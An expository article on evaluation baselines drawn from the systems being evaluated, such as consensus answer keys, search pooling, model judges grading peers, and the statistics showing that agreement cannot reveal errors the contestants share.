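# Evaluation baselines drawn from the systems or experts being evaluated

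## How a group of contestants comes to supply its own yardstick

Evaluating search engines, forecasters, radiologists or chatbots means comparing their results with some standard. In a school examination, the standard is an answer key written before anyone takes it. Many evaluations have no such key, or only a partial one, so their organisers use the contestants' own work to supply what is missing. They may treat the majority answer as correct, rate a question as hard because many contestants missed it, fill a gap in one contestant's results with a figure from the others' results, or have the contestants mark each other.

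A *self-referential baseline* is a reference answer, difficulty estimate, filled-in score or grade that comes wholly or partly from the group being evaluated. An *outside answer* is a reference answer obtained without any member of that group, such as an event's outcome, a biopsy result, a checked proof or the work of an independent expert. Outside answers can also be wrong, because laboratories mislabel samples and experts make mistakes, but these errors are less likely to fall on the same items as the contestants' errors.

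Contestants' mistakes tend to coincide. A *shared error* is an item that two or more members of the group get wrong, often with the same wrong answer. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) measures how often wrong answers match among three AI models answering multiple-choice questions about images. When two models missed the same question, they picked the same wrong option in 64 to 74 percent of cases. Shuffling the items, so that the models' answers no longer belonged to the same question, lowered the figure to 26 or 27 percent. A *shared blind spot* is a whole class of items on which most of the group makes shared errors.

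When the contestants supply the standard, any error they share appears in both the answer and the key, so the comparison does not reveal it.

### Reference answers

Contestants supply their own yardstick most directly when their majority or pooled answers become the answer key, called a *consensus key*. Jukiewicz (2025), in *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment*, had 18 language models (text-generating programs like those behind ChatGPT) grade 6,081 student answers from a programming course. No model's agreement with the teachers' grades exceeded 0.470, on a statistic where 1 means perfect agreement. Jukiewicz then replaced the teachers' grades with the most common grade among the 18 models, and most of the models scored above 0.8. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had come closest to the teachers, dropped to second from the bottom. Anyone who saw only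 the second set of scores would conclude that automatic grading works well and that Claude 3.5 Haiku is bad at it.

If most of the models mark half-right programs too harshly, the harsh mark wins the vote and counts as correct. The teachers graded more generously than every model, but that doesn't settle who was right. Jukiewicz leaves open both that the models share the same mistake and that the teachers were tired or lenient.

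Consensus keys can also work very well. Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026), in *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, showed four chatbots eye-test charts on which the letter E points in one of four directions. The correct directions were known from the charts' design, so each model's true accuracy could be measured. Across eight combinations of model and operating mode, agreement with the majority label had a correlation of 0.998 with accuracy. Each model's own answers counted toward the majority label, which inflates the correlation slightly. More importantly, as Wasif and colleagues point out, the result depends on the most common answer being right on most charts. If the models share a bias, the majority label will have it too.

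Search evaluation uses a milder form, called *pooling*. Nobody can read millions of documents for every query, so the organisers merge the top results of all the participating systems and have people judge only those. Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, describes how this works at TREC, the search-evaluation campaign of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Human assessors decide what is relevant, and documents outside the pool count as irrelevant. The contestants therefore influence only which documents are judged. They share an error when they all miss a relevant document. Once the pool closes, they appear to have found every relevant document, and a later system that retrieves the missed one gets no credit for it.

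A language model can also write the reference solutions. Its mistakes then become part of the answer key, and any contestant that makes the same mistakes gets credit for them. Soboroff adds that an answer key limits the performance that can be measured. A system better than the model that wrote the key must differ from the key somewhere, and it loses marks wherever it does.

### Difficulty calibration

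*Difficulty calibration* means estimating how hard an item is, here from how the group did on it. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, places AI models on a single scale even when they took different tests. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a loop: models count as more capable if they score well on difficult benchmarks, and benchmarks count as more difficult if capable models score badly on them. In the formula from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

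1 / (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b)))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b a slope for how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. The statistical fit estimates all three quantities together from the table of scores and uses no other data. Two models pin down the scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a value on the index is a position relative to those two.

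Each benchmark still has its own answer key, which the group does not influence. The shared error enters during the fit. Suppose every model fails the same fifth of the questions on one benchmark, because all of them have the same gap in their training or because the key is faulty. The fit can account for the lost points by raising D_b and leaving the capabilities roughly unchanged. The published results then show a hard benchmark, with no sign of a weakness common to all the models.

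### Imputed scores

An *imputed score* is a value that the organisers fill in when a participant does not provide an answer or result. ForecastBench, a running contest in which language models and people estimate the probability of future events, takes half its questions from prediction markets and similar platforms. Under the rules in Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, a model that skipped one of these questions was given the platform's crowd forecast. The model therefore inherited any error in that forecast and appeared exactly as skilled as the crowd on that question. This did not affect the top of the table, because the leading models answered every question. By August 2026, according to Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, the organisers were filling gaps with a forecast of 50 percent instead.

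The same rules also use the crowd to score forecasts on market questions that are still open. These questions have no outcome yet, so Karger and colleagues used the squared distance from the crowd's latest forecast as a provisional score, with lower being better. Suppose the crowd puts an event at 90 percent and one forecaster puts it at 30. The forecaster's provisional score is 0.36, while someone who copied the crowd gets a perfect 0. If the event then doesn't happen, the forecaster's final score is 0.09 and the copier's is 0.81, which reverses their provisional ranking.

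### Peer grading

In peer grading, the contestants or others like them award the marks. The grader is now usually a *model judge*, a language model that grades the output of other models. *The Metanym Game* (2026) has models rate one another with no ground truth, and gives each judge more weight the more the other judges agree with it. The method explicitly assumes that "the only thing competent judges share is the truth", so "a misunderstanding shared by the judges reads as truth".

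When judges are weighted by how often they agree with each other, a shared misunderstanding distorts both the grades and the weights, because a judge that notices it disagrees with its peers and loses influence. The published table then shows high marks and strong agreement among the judges. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) defines *false agreement* as two evaluators accepting the same false claim. Someone who sees only the verdicts on that claim can't tell false agreement from two evaluators being right.

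### How close the contestant stands to the reference

A contestant and its reference are most strongly dependent when the contestant helped make the reference. All 18 graders in the programming course had a vote in the consensus key, and every system in a search pool contributed documents to that pool.

The reference may instead come from a contestant's close relatives, such as an earlier version from the same developer or a model whose output the contestant was trained on. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how a judge's favouritism varies with how closely it is related to the model being judged. The study trained small "student" models on text from a larger model and had large models judge the students. Its score is roughly the percentage by which a student's win rate under a related judge exceeds its average win rate under a related and an unrelated judge.

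| Who wrote the student's training text | Excess in the related judge's favour |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model descended from the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Another model of the judge's series | 8.9% |
| A model of the same developer, from a different series | 2.8% |

These figures all come from pairing an OpenAI judge with a Google one. The first row uses GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the last two rows use other models from the same companies. When Li and colleagues paired GPT-4o with Llama 3.3, the excess was about zero for the same small model, even where each judge had written the training text. So kinship between a judge and a contestant is a reason to suspect bias but doesn't guarantee it.

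The weakest form of dependence is belonging to the same broad population, as with models from rival companies that learned from much the same web pages, or doctors who trained on the same textbooks. Even this kind can be harmful. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families, reading each model's verdicts from its internal activations. Errors were less correlated across families (0.26) than within them (0.36). But the rate of false agreement was similar, at 8.9 percent of false claims across families and 9.8 percent within them. With another way of reading the activations, it was slightly higher across families.

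Two quantities describe how much a group's shared mistakes limit it. The *effective number of votes* is the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as a panel of correlated ones. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Kohli that nine leading model judges were worth about two independent ones. The *all-wrong rate* is the share of items that every member gets wrong. No method of choosing among the members' answers can produce the right answer on those items.

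### Why evaluators accept the arrangement

Evaluators take the yardstick from the contestants themselves mostly to save money and time. By Soboroff's account, a typical TREC task takes a team of six contractors two to four weeks to judge, on top of training and supervision. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) count it as an advantage that a language model produces the same kind of labels almost instantly, so researchers can evaluate more often and on more material.

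Sometimes an organiser cannot get an independent answer key at any price. One ForecastBench question from September 2025 was whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030, and an organiser who wants a ranking before then can only compare each forecast with other people's. Matters of taste may have no correct answer. In a very narrow specialism, the people being evaluated may be the only ones competent to write the key.

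Contestants who enter in different years answer different questions, so raw averages would favor whoever got the easier ones. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that ForecastBench adjusts for question difficulty. It estimates the difficulty of market questions from the market's own error, and the difficulty of its other questions from the forecasters' results.

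### Relative and absolute claims

Whether this matters depends on what the evaluator claims. A *relative* claim ranks contestants (A beats B), while an *absolute* claim states a level (A is right 90 percent of the time). An error that all contestants share raises all their scores and can leave the ranking unchanged. The ranking may be wrong when only some contestants share the error.

Dietz and colleagues demonstrated both kinds of damage in one experiment. They compared the grades that Umbrela, a model judge, and human assessors gave to 60 search systems. The two sets of grades differed on which system was better in about 8 percent of pairs. The researchers then made the evaluation circular by re-sorting every system's results by Umbrela's own grades and grading them again. Disagreement rose to 18 percent of pairs. Most of the pairwise order survived, but agreement was much weaker among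 the top 20 systems, where claims of progress usually arise. The absolute scores became worthless, with twelve systems scoring above 0.95 out of 1 by Umbrela's grades but between 0.68 and 0.72 by the human assessors' grades.

### What kinds of evidence there are

Mathematical derivations show how much a given amount of shared error would distort a score or ranking. Evaluators have to measure the shared error separately, usually with an audit that checks the contestants against outside answers. An audit can cover only questions for which someone can get outside answers, and the group may be weakest on other questions.

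When outside answers are expensive, evaluators can collect them for a small sample, called an *anchor set*, and use it to check or correct the self-referential baseline. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) does this for automatic evaluators of AI agents. Its human annotators labelled 120 episodes without seeing any automatic verdict, because disagreement among evaluators cannot show which of them is correct.

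Controlled experiments, such as the one with the student models, change only the relation between judge and contestant, so they can establish a cause, though in models trained for the purpose. Re-ranking all the contestants in an evaluation under two different answer keys shows whether their published order would have changed. Studies of human experts who serve as each other's standard show which effects occur without software.

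Live leaderboards show how the rules affect real entrants, but without a control group. On ForecastBench, the published index of the superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, fell 4.7 points in four months of 2026, even though they had made their forecasts in July 2024 and changed none of them. Dominus traced the fall to the index's rescaling constant, the market's average error over the whole pool of questions, which had risen as the pool got harder.

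## What agreement can and cannot reveal in theory

### A system marked against a faulty key

When an answer key contains mistakes, a system's score depends on how often the system is wrong, how often the key is wrong, and how often both are wrong on the same items. For yes/no questions the relation is exact. Let *e* be the share of items the system gets wrong, *k* the share the key gets wrong, and *J* the share both get wrong. The system earns a mark wherever its answer matches the key's. That happens on the items both get right, a share of 1 − e − k + J (subtracting e and k removes the jointly wrong items twice, so J puts them back once). It also happens on the items both get wrong, because with only two possible answers two wrong ones must be the same. Adding the two shares gives

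measured accuracy = 1 − e − k + 2J

True accuracy is 1 − e, so the faulty key changes the score by 2J − k. The key's errors raise the system's score when the system shares more than half of them (J > k/2).

Suppose the key is wrong on 10 percent of items.

| System | True accuracy | Items where system and key are both wrong | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 8% | 91% |
| B | 90% | 1% | 82% |
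| A perfect system | 100% | 0% | 90% |

In a hypothetical example, three systems answer 1,000 items and are scored against a key that contains errors. System A answers 850 correctly. It loses marks for 20 of these because the key is wrong, and gains marks for 80 wrong answers that match the key, so it scores 910. System B answers 900 correctly, loses 90 marks and gains 10 in the same way, so it scores 820. The third system answers every item correctly but scores at most 900, because the key is wrong on at least 100 items. System A ranks first, although it is the least accurate of the three.

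System B's errors are independent of the key's, since 10 percent of 10 percent is 1 percent. Under independence, J equals ek and the change in the score becomes −k(1 − 2e), so the score falls for any system that is right more than half the time. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* describes the same pattern, with accuracy commonly underestimated when the errors are independent and overestimated when they are strongly correlated.

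*Different latent class models were used and evaluated* gives a medical example of scores that are too low. The reference for infection with campylobacter, a gut bacterium, was a laboratory culture, which misses some infections but almost never reports one that isn't there. When a newer test found an infection the culture had missed, the result counted as a false alarm. The study estimated from 623 patient samples that scoring against the culture understated the accuracy of every newer test.

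The formula also shows when a ranking stays correct. The measured gap between two systems equals their true gap plus twice the difference in their J. If both systems err independently of the key, the gap shrinks to 1 − 2k times its true size, so a 5-point lead measures as 4 points when the key is 10 percent wrong. The order can change when one system shares many of the key's errors and the other shares few. In simulated comparisons of two medical tests, *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found strong bias in the difference between the tests only in that case. A consensus key tends to create this imbalance when some systems resemble the majority more than others do.

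An evaluator who knew k, and knew the errors to be independent, could correct for the key's errors by solving the formula for e. With measured accuracy M, e = (1 − k − M)/(1 − 2k). For system B this gives the correct 10 percent. For system A it gives an error rate of −1.25 percent, which is impossible, so A must share errors with the key. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* derives corrections for medical tests scored against an imperfect reference. But with a self-referential baseline, the evaluator usually doesn't know k, and measuring it requires outside answers.

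Multiple-choice questions add one complication, because a system and a key can both be wrong and still differ. Let *s* be the share of jointly wrong items on which they give the same wrong answer. Then

measured accuracy = 1 − e − k + (1 + s)J

and the score exceeds true accuracy when J is larger than k/(1 + s). If wrong answers fell at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question, s would be one third, and a system would have to share three quarters of the key's errors before it profited. In practice wrong answers cluster, and in the audit of image questions described earlier they matched about 70 percent of the time. With s at 0.7, sharing 59 percent of the key's errors is enough. System A would measure 88.6 percent under that value, and 85.7 percent if wrong answers fell at random. With free-text answers, if no two wrong answers ever match, s is zero and the score can't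 exceed true accuracy, because only right answers earn marks.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

Since nobody knows how faulty a consensus key is, statisticians have tried to estimate each system's accuracy without one, using only the pattern of agreement. Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979. It starts by treating the majority answer to each item as provisionally true and counts how often each system departs from it. It then recalculates the probable answer to each item, giving more weight to the systems that looked reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

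The method assumes that errors are independent given the true answer, so knowing that one system got an item wrong does not help predict whether another did. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) note in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* that, under this assumption, a weighted vote with accurate weights is the best possible way to combine the answers.

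With three systems and yes/no items, half of them truly "yes", the calculation fits on a few lines. Assume that each system is equally accurate on both kinds of item, and let p₁ and p₂ be the accuracies of the first two systems. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Rearranging gives

2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

The three pairs of systems supply three such equations for three unknown accuracies, and the solution for the first system is

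(2p₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1)/(2a₂₃ − 1)

A square root can be positive or negative, so the data fit equally well whether the systems are right 80 percent of the time or wrong 80 percent of the time. The analyst has to assume that the systems do better than chance.

That assumption can fail for part of the material. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) tested models that check whether an answer matches a reference answer. The smallest model accepted 78.6 percent of non-matching answers. Its verdicts still carried some information, because it accepted matching answers more often. But running it repeatedly and taking the majority verdict would accept most of the non-matching answers.

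If three systems are each right on 80 percent of the items and their errors are independent, each pair agrees on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent of items. Then 2 × 0.68 − 1 is 0.36, its square root is 0.6, and the estimated accuracy is 80 percent, which is correct.

Suppose instead that all three are wrong on the same 10 percent of items, evenly divided between "yes" and "no", and err independently on the rest. To be right on 80 percent overall, each must be wrong on one ninth of the remaining items. Each pair then agrees on all of the shared failures and on 65/81 of the remaining items, or 82.2 percent of all items. The same calculation gives an estimated accuracy of 90.1 percent.

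| | The estimate | The truth |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each system | 90.1% | 80% |
| Majority answer is right | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Unanimous answer is right | 99.9% | 86.2% |
| All three are wrong | 0.1% | 10.1% |

The estimator counts almost all of the shared failures as correct answers. The error is largest for the unanimous answers, since every shared failure is unanimous. When the systems split two to one, the majority is right 88.9 percent of the time, slightly more often than when all three agree, so a person who reviewed only the split items would be checking the more reliable answers.

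### Why the votes cannot expose a shared error

With three systems, this estimate fits the data perfectly even though it is far off. Three independent systems with 90.1 percent accuracy would produce every combination of votes exactly as often as the three systems with the shared failure do.

With a fourth or fifth system, an analyst could notice that unanimous votes are more common than independence allows, but could not tell which of two explanations is correct. Perhaps 10 percent of the items fool every system, as in the example. Or perhaps 10 percent are so easy that every system gets them right, with independent errors on the rest, in which case each system is right on 90 percent of items instead of 80. The votes are the same in both cases, however many systems take part, because changing the true answer to an item does not change any system's vote.

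Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, states the general result that any statistic based only on whether systems match each other contains no information about the errors they share. Each answer can be treated as the truth, reversed if a shared error affects the item, and reversed again if the system makes an error of its own. When an analyst compares two systems' answers, the truth and the shared error affect both equally and cancel out, leaving only the systems' own errors.

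Gun demonstrates the result with four language models that read US companies' annual reports and flag numerical limits in their loan terms, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. Changing a rule the models shared, so that loan contracts attached to a report also counted, raised the share of reports each model flagged by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points, but the rate at which any two models disagreed changed by at most 0.3 points. Measures of agreement that correct for chance were no more informative, since Cohen's kappa rose for all six pairs of models while Gwet's AC1 fell for all six.

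Gun also fitted the Dawid–Skene model to the votes. When all four models found no limit in a report, the fitted model put the probability that the report contained one below 1 in 10,000. Other models that read a sample of the reports in full found limits in about 5 percent of such cases. The fit was poor because every pair of models both voted "yes" more often than independence predicts. The poor fit would have warned an analyst that something was wrong, but it would not have shown how many of the unanimous answers were errors.

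Medical statisticians face the same obstacle in *latent class models*, which estimate the accuracy of several tests when no definitive test exists. Three yes/no tests can produce eight combinations of results, and since the frequencies must add up to one, the data supply seven independent numbers. A model that assumes the tests err independently already has seven unknowns: how common the disease is, how often each test detects it, and how often each test clears a healthy patient. Adding a term for shared errors leaves more unknowns than numbers, so the estimate is no longer unique, as Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe explain in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* (2021).

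Using more tests provides more data, but also allows more ways for errors to coincide. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) cites a finding by Albert and Dodd that models with different assumptions about dependence can fit the same data equally well but give different accuracy estimates. Choosing the best-fitting model therefore doesn't show which estimate is right.

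Agreement reveals even less without any restriction on how errors coincide. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) considers a panel of models that label texts, for instance as toxic or harmless, and shows that their votes are compatible with any true share of toxic texts from 0 to 100 percent. This is because the votes on toxic texts could follow the same distribution as the votes on harmless ones, in which case mixing the two groups in any proportion would reproduce the observed votes. A method that always reports an interval, and is guaranteed to cover the true share 95 percent of the time in all circumstances, must therefore report the whole range from 0 to 100 percent at least 90 percent of the time.

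The proof relies on a worthless panel, whose votes have nothing to do with the truth. To exclude such a panel on the grounds that nobody would use one, the analyst needs a minimum for how much better than worthless the panel is. Requiring toxic texts to attract at least as many "toxic" votes as harmless ones isn't enough, because a panel that votes "toxic" equally often on both satisfies the requirement. Chen and colleagues show how a minimum from outside testing limits the possible share of toxic texts. If the panel flags at least a share *a* of toxic texts, clears at least a share *b* of harmless ones, and flags a share *w* of all texts, then the true share of toxic texts lies between (w + b − 1)/b and w/a. With a = 0.8, b = 0.9 and 30 percent of texts flagged, the true share is between 22 and 37.5 percent.

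### How error rates and correlation determine the overlap

The amount of false agreement between two evaluators depends on how often each accepts a false claim and on how strongly those errors coincide. Gorbett and colleagues write the relation as follows. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each evaluator accepts, and ρ the correlation between their errors, which is 0 for independent errors and positive when they tend to fall on the same claims. The share of false claims that both accept is

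false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The product p₁p₂ is the overlap expected by chance, and the other term is the overlap due to correlation. Whatever the correlation, false agreement can't exceed the smaller of p₁ and p₂ or fall below p₁ + p₂ − 1 when that is positive.

If one evaluator accepts 10 percent of false claims and the other accepts 5 percent, both will accept the same 0.5 percent of false claims when their errors are independent. This overlap can be as high as 5 percent without any change in either evaluator's accuracy. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the overlap is about 2.5 percent, and disagreement exposes only about half of the better evaluator's errors, compared with 90 percent under independence.

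A more independent second evaluator isn't always an improvement. If one that accepts 15 percent of false claims replaces the one that accepts 5 percent, and the correlation falls from 0.3 to 0.1, false agreement rises slightly, to 2.6 percent, because the loss of accuracy outweighs the gain in independence.

The upper bound also provides a test of Dawid–Skene estimates. False agreement can't exceed the smaller true error rate, so an estimate that puts the smaller error rate below the measured false agreement must be too low. Gorbett and colleagues applied this test to the text outputs of pairs of language models. The estimate failed for 51 of 78 pairs on claims about whether film reviews were positive or negative, and for 9 of 105 on simple factual statements, such as which of two numbers is larger. The method's reliability therefore varies a good deal with the material. Finding the failures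 also required the correct labels.

### How many independent votes a panel is worth

For panels of more than two, correlation translates into the effective number of votes. Suppose *n* judges score an item, their errors all have the same variance σ², and each pair of judges has the same error correlation ρ. The variance of the panel's average error is

σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

A panel of m independent judges would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

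effective number of votes = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The effective number of votes is n when the judges' errors are uncorrelated and 1 when they are perfectly correlated. As the panel grows, this number approaches a limit of 1/ρ. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average error correlation of 0.39 among the nine model judges mentioned earlier on one set of questions, which gives 2.2 effective votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than 2.6.

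The formula assumes that all pairs are about equally correlated, so it may not hold for a panel with two tight cliques or one judge who differs from all the others. Kohli therefore also calculated the figure from the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, which doesn't require this assumption, and got nearly the same result.

Larger panels can also create false confidence, because adding judges can make scores much steadier while barely reducing their bias. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, separates a judge's lasting bias from the random variation between one judgment and the next. Twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 reduce bias only about as well as 1.1 independent judges would, but their random variation, which isn't correlated, falls to 29 percent of a single judge's.

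The ρ in these formulas is the correlation between errors, which can't be calculated from the votes alone because it depends on which answers are wrong. In the example of the three systems with a shared failure, the true error correlation is 0.44, which makes the panel equivalent to 1.6 independent votes. The Dawid–Skene estimate fits the same votes perfectly but implies a correlation of zero, which would make the panel equivalent to three.

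### Why pairwise correlation leaves the all-wrong rate open

Even an evaluator who knows every system's accuracy and every pairwise correlation can't calculate the all-wrong rate. Josef Chen proves this in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) with two imaginary groups of three systems. In each group, the four situations in the table are equally common.

| Situation | Who is wrong in the first group | Who is wrong in the second group |
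|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | X only |
| 2 | X and Y | Y only |
| 3 | X and Z | Z only |
| 4 | Y and Z | X, Y and Z |

In both groups, each system is wrong half the time and each pair is wrong together a quarter of the time, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But the systems are never all wrong at once in the first group, while in the second they are all wrong 25 percent of the time. This difference affects how much combining the systems can help. In the first group at least one system is always right, so a perfect method of choosing among the answers would score 100 percent, although a majority vote would score only 25. In the second group a majority vote scores 75 percent, and no method of choosing can do better.

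Correlation becomes a less reliable guide to the all-wrong rate as groups grow. Chen considers systems that all fail together on a fixed share of items and err independently on the rest. Adding systems lowers the all-wrong rate towards that share but never below it. In the earlier example, with shared failures on 10 percent of items, the rate is 10.1 percent for three systems and 10.0 percent for thirty. A Gaussian copula, a common statistical model of correlated errors, would match the same pairwise figures but predict an all-wrong rate that shrinks towards zero as systems are added. Evaluators therefore have to count all-wrong cases directly, on items with known answers.

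### Judges who give scores

Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that scores on a scale, like yes/no votes, cannot reveal how much error judges share. They describe each judge's score for an answer as the answer's true quality, plus the judge's general leniency or severity on that question, plus an error that depends on the answer. If we add any quantity that varies from answer to answer and averages zero to the true quality, and subtract it from every judge's error, the scores and the disagreement between judges stay the same, but the shared error changes.

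Suppose every judge gives longer answers one extra point. The scores would be the same whether longer answers really are a point better or all the judges favour length. Afrin and Shihab conclude that scores and disagreement can't identify an error that all the judges share without an outside anchor or further assumptions about the structure of the errors.

A panel whose judges disagree more can even be more accurate. Suppose each judge's error has a part shared by all the judges and an independent part. Averaging the scores reduces only the independent parts, which are also the only source of disagreement. If ten judges have a shared error with a variance of 4 and independent errors with a variance of 1 each, their average score has an error variance of 4.1, and the expected spread between them is 0.9. If they instead have no shared error and independent errors with a variance of 4 each,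 the expected spread is four times as large, at 3.6, but the error variance of their average score is only 0.4, about a tenth as large.

An evaluator who estimates each judge's error by subtracting the same imperfect measure of quality, called an anchor, from the judge's score carries the anchor's mistakes into every estimate. Those mistakes look exactly like an error the judges share. Afrin and Shihab show that two anchors with independent mistakes solve the problem, because the mistakes cancel when the evaluator compares the judges' apparent errors under one anchor with those under the other. They recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact automatic check and a separate judge, rather than two closely related language models.

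### When agreement is enough

When two systems or experts disagree, at least one of them is wrong. If two systems give different answers to 20 percent of yes/no questions, their error rates must add up to at least 20 percent, so at least one system is wrong on 10 percent or more. This is only a minimum, but it holds whether or not their errors are independent.

If errors are independent given the truth, agreement can reveal each system's accuracy. Three systems that beat chance are enough, as the worked example showed. Two can be enough if the evaluator has two groups of items with different shares of true "yes" answers, a design that Hui and Walter described in 1980. The two groups supply six independent frequencies to solve for six unknowns, provided that each system has the same error rates in both groups. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) applies this design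 to items grouped by a predictive model's score. Independence is more plausible for tests that work in different ways than for tests that measure the same thing. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives the example of tests that detect the same biological marker. It adds that the severity of a disease can affect every test at once, so different mechanisms don't guarantee independence.

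Correlated errors do less harm when the evaluator knows how they are correlated. Balasubramanian and colleagues construct a case in which each judge individually does no better than chance. When the true answer is "yes", the judges tend to agree with one another, whether on "yes" or "no", and when it is "no", they split. An evaluator who knows this pattern can infer the answer from how lopsided the vote is, with an error rate that approaches zero as the panel grows. If the evaluator instead assumes the judges are independent, the votes provide no useful information, however many judges there are. In a variant where each judge is better than chance, assuming independence still leaves a fixed share of errors that adding judges doesn't remove. But the better method requires knowing the pattern of dependence, which an evaluator can't in general learn from unlabelled votes.

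An evaluator who wants only a ranking needs less. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, study judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect. Suppose a judge passes a share *t* of correct answers and a share *f* of wrong ones. A contestant whose answers are correct at a rate π then has a pass rate of

f + (t − f)π

Suppose a judge passes correct answers at rate t and wrong answers at rate f. If t is larger than f, and both are the same for every contestant, a more accurate contestant always gets a higher pass rate, so the ranking is right even when t, f and the true accuracies are unknown. If judges treat everyone equally except themselves, two judges and four contestants are enough to get the ranking right, with each judge's marks for itself left out.

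The condition that t and f are the same for everyone doesn't hold for systems A and B. A key or judge that shares A's mistakes passes more of A's wrong answers than of B's, so f differs between them. Pass rates alone don't show whether the condition holds, because that depends on which errors the key or judge shares with each system.

On scales with three or more levels, knowing that a judge treats two contestants alike generally isn't enough to tell which is better. For example, a judge might mark 100 answers from each contestant as poor, fair or good, worth 1, 2 and 3 points. The first contestant gets 20 poor, 60 fair and 20 good marks, and the second gets 30, 35 and 35. If the judge is accurate, the second contestant leads by an average of 2.05 points to 2.00. But if the judge marks half of all poor answers as fair, the first contestant really has 40 poor answers and the second has 60,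 so the first leads by 1.80 to 1.75. Both explanations fit the marks exactly, and in both the judge treats the contestants alike. Vossler and colleagues prove that this ambiguity persists with unlimited data and any number of judges, unless the contestants are far apart or the evaluator has other knowledge of how the judges make mistakes.

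## Shared errors counted against independent answers

Researchers can't tell from votes alone how many errors a group shares, so they count shared errors on questions with known answers. Most use benchmarks, public sets of test questions whose answer keys the tested models had no part in writing. By these counts, language models fail together much more often than they would if their errors were independent. Agreement between models is still informative, but how informative depends heavily on the model and the material.

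### Wrong answers in common

The largest count, by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, covers more than 350 models. They used published answers from 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, and from 349 models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often both picked the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. The average on Helm was 60 percent, compared with the 33 percent expected from random picks among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random picks.

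Some of the closest matches have no known explanation. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both missed about 22 percent of the Helm questions, and they chose the same wrong option on 99.9 percent of those. Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two.

Pairs of models from the same company matched more often than other pairs, by 2.2 percentage points on Helm and 6.6 on Hugging Face. Two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched more often than two average models, by 13.5 points on Helm and 5 on Hugging Face. According to Kim and colleagues, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a measure that also uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

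This trend doesn't necessarily mean that better models reason more alike. Accurate models rarely miss easy questions, and the ones they miss may have an especially tempting wrong option. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong options as equal. Sometimes the answer key is wrong and both models are right.

Shared wrong answers limit the accuracy of a majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models took a test of Colombian law, and those that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority was right on only 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent.

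### Panels that fail all at once

Kohli's panel of nine judges from seven model families, which was worth 2.18 independent votes, labeled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The majority answer of 100 human annotators counted as correct. All nine judges were right on 290 pairs, and all nine were wrong on 51. If they had made errors independently at the same rates, all nine would be expected to be wrong on fewer than one pair.

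Some items are harder than others, which makes errors coincide even if the judges have nothing else in common. Kohli therefore simulated independent judges who make more mistakes on harder items. Their majority vote was right about 94 percent of the time, compared with 72.0 percent for the real panel. However, Kohli measured difficulty by how much the annotators disagreed, so the simulation does not account for items that people find easy and models find hard. The judges also shared a leaning toward "contradiction", which made up 51 percent of the wrong answers on the items that all nine missed, although it was the correct answer to only 16.5 percent of all items.

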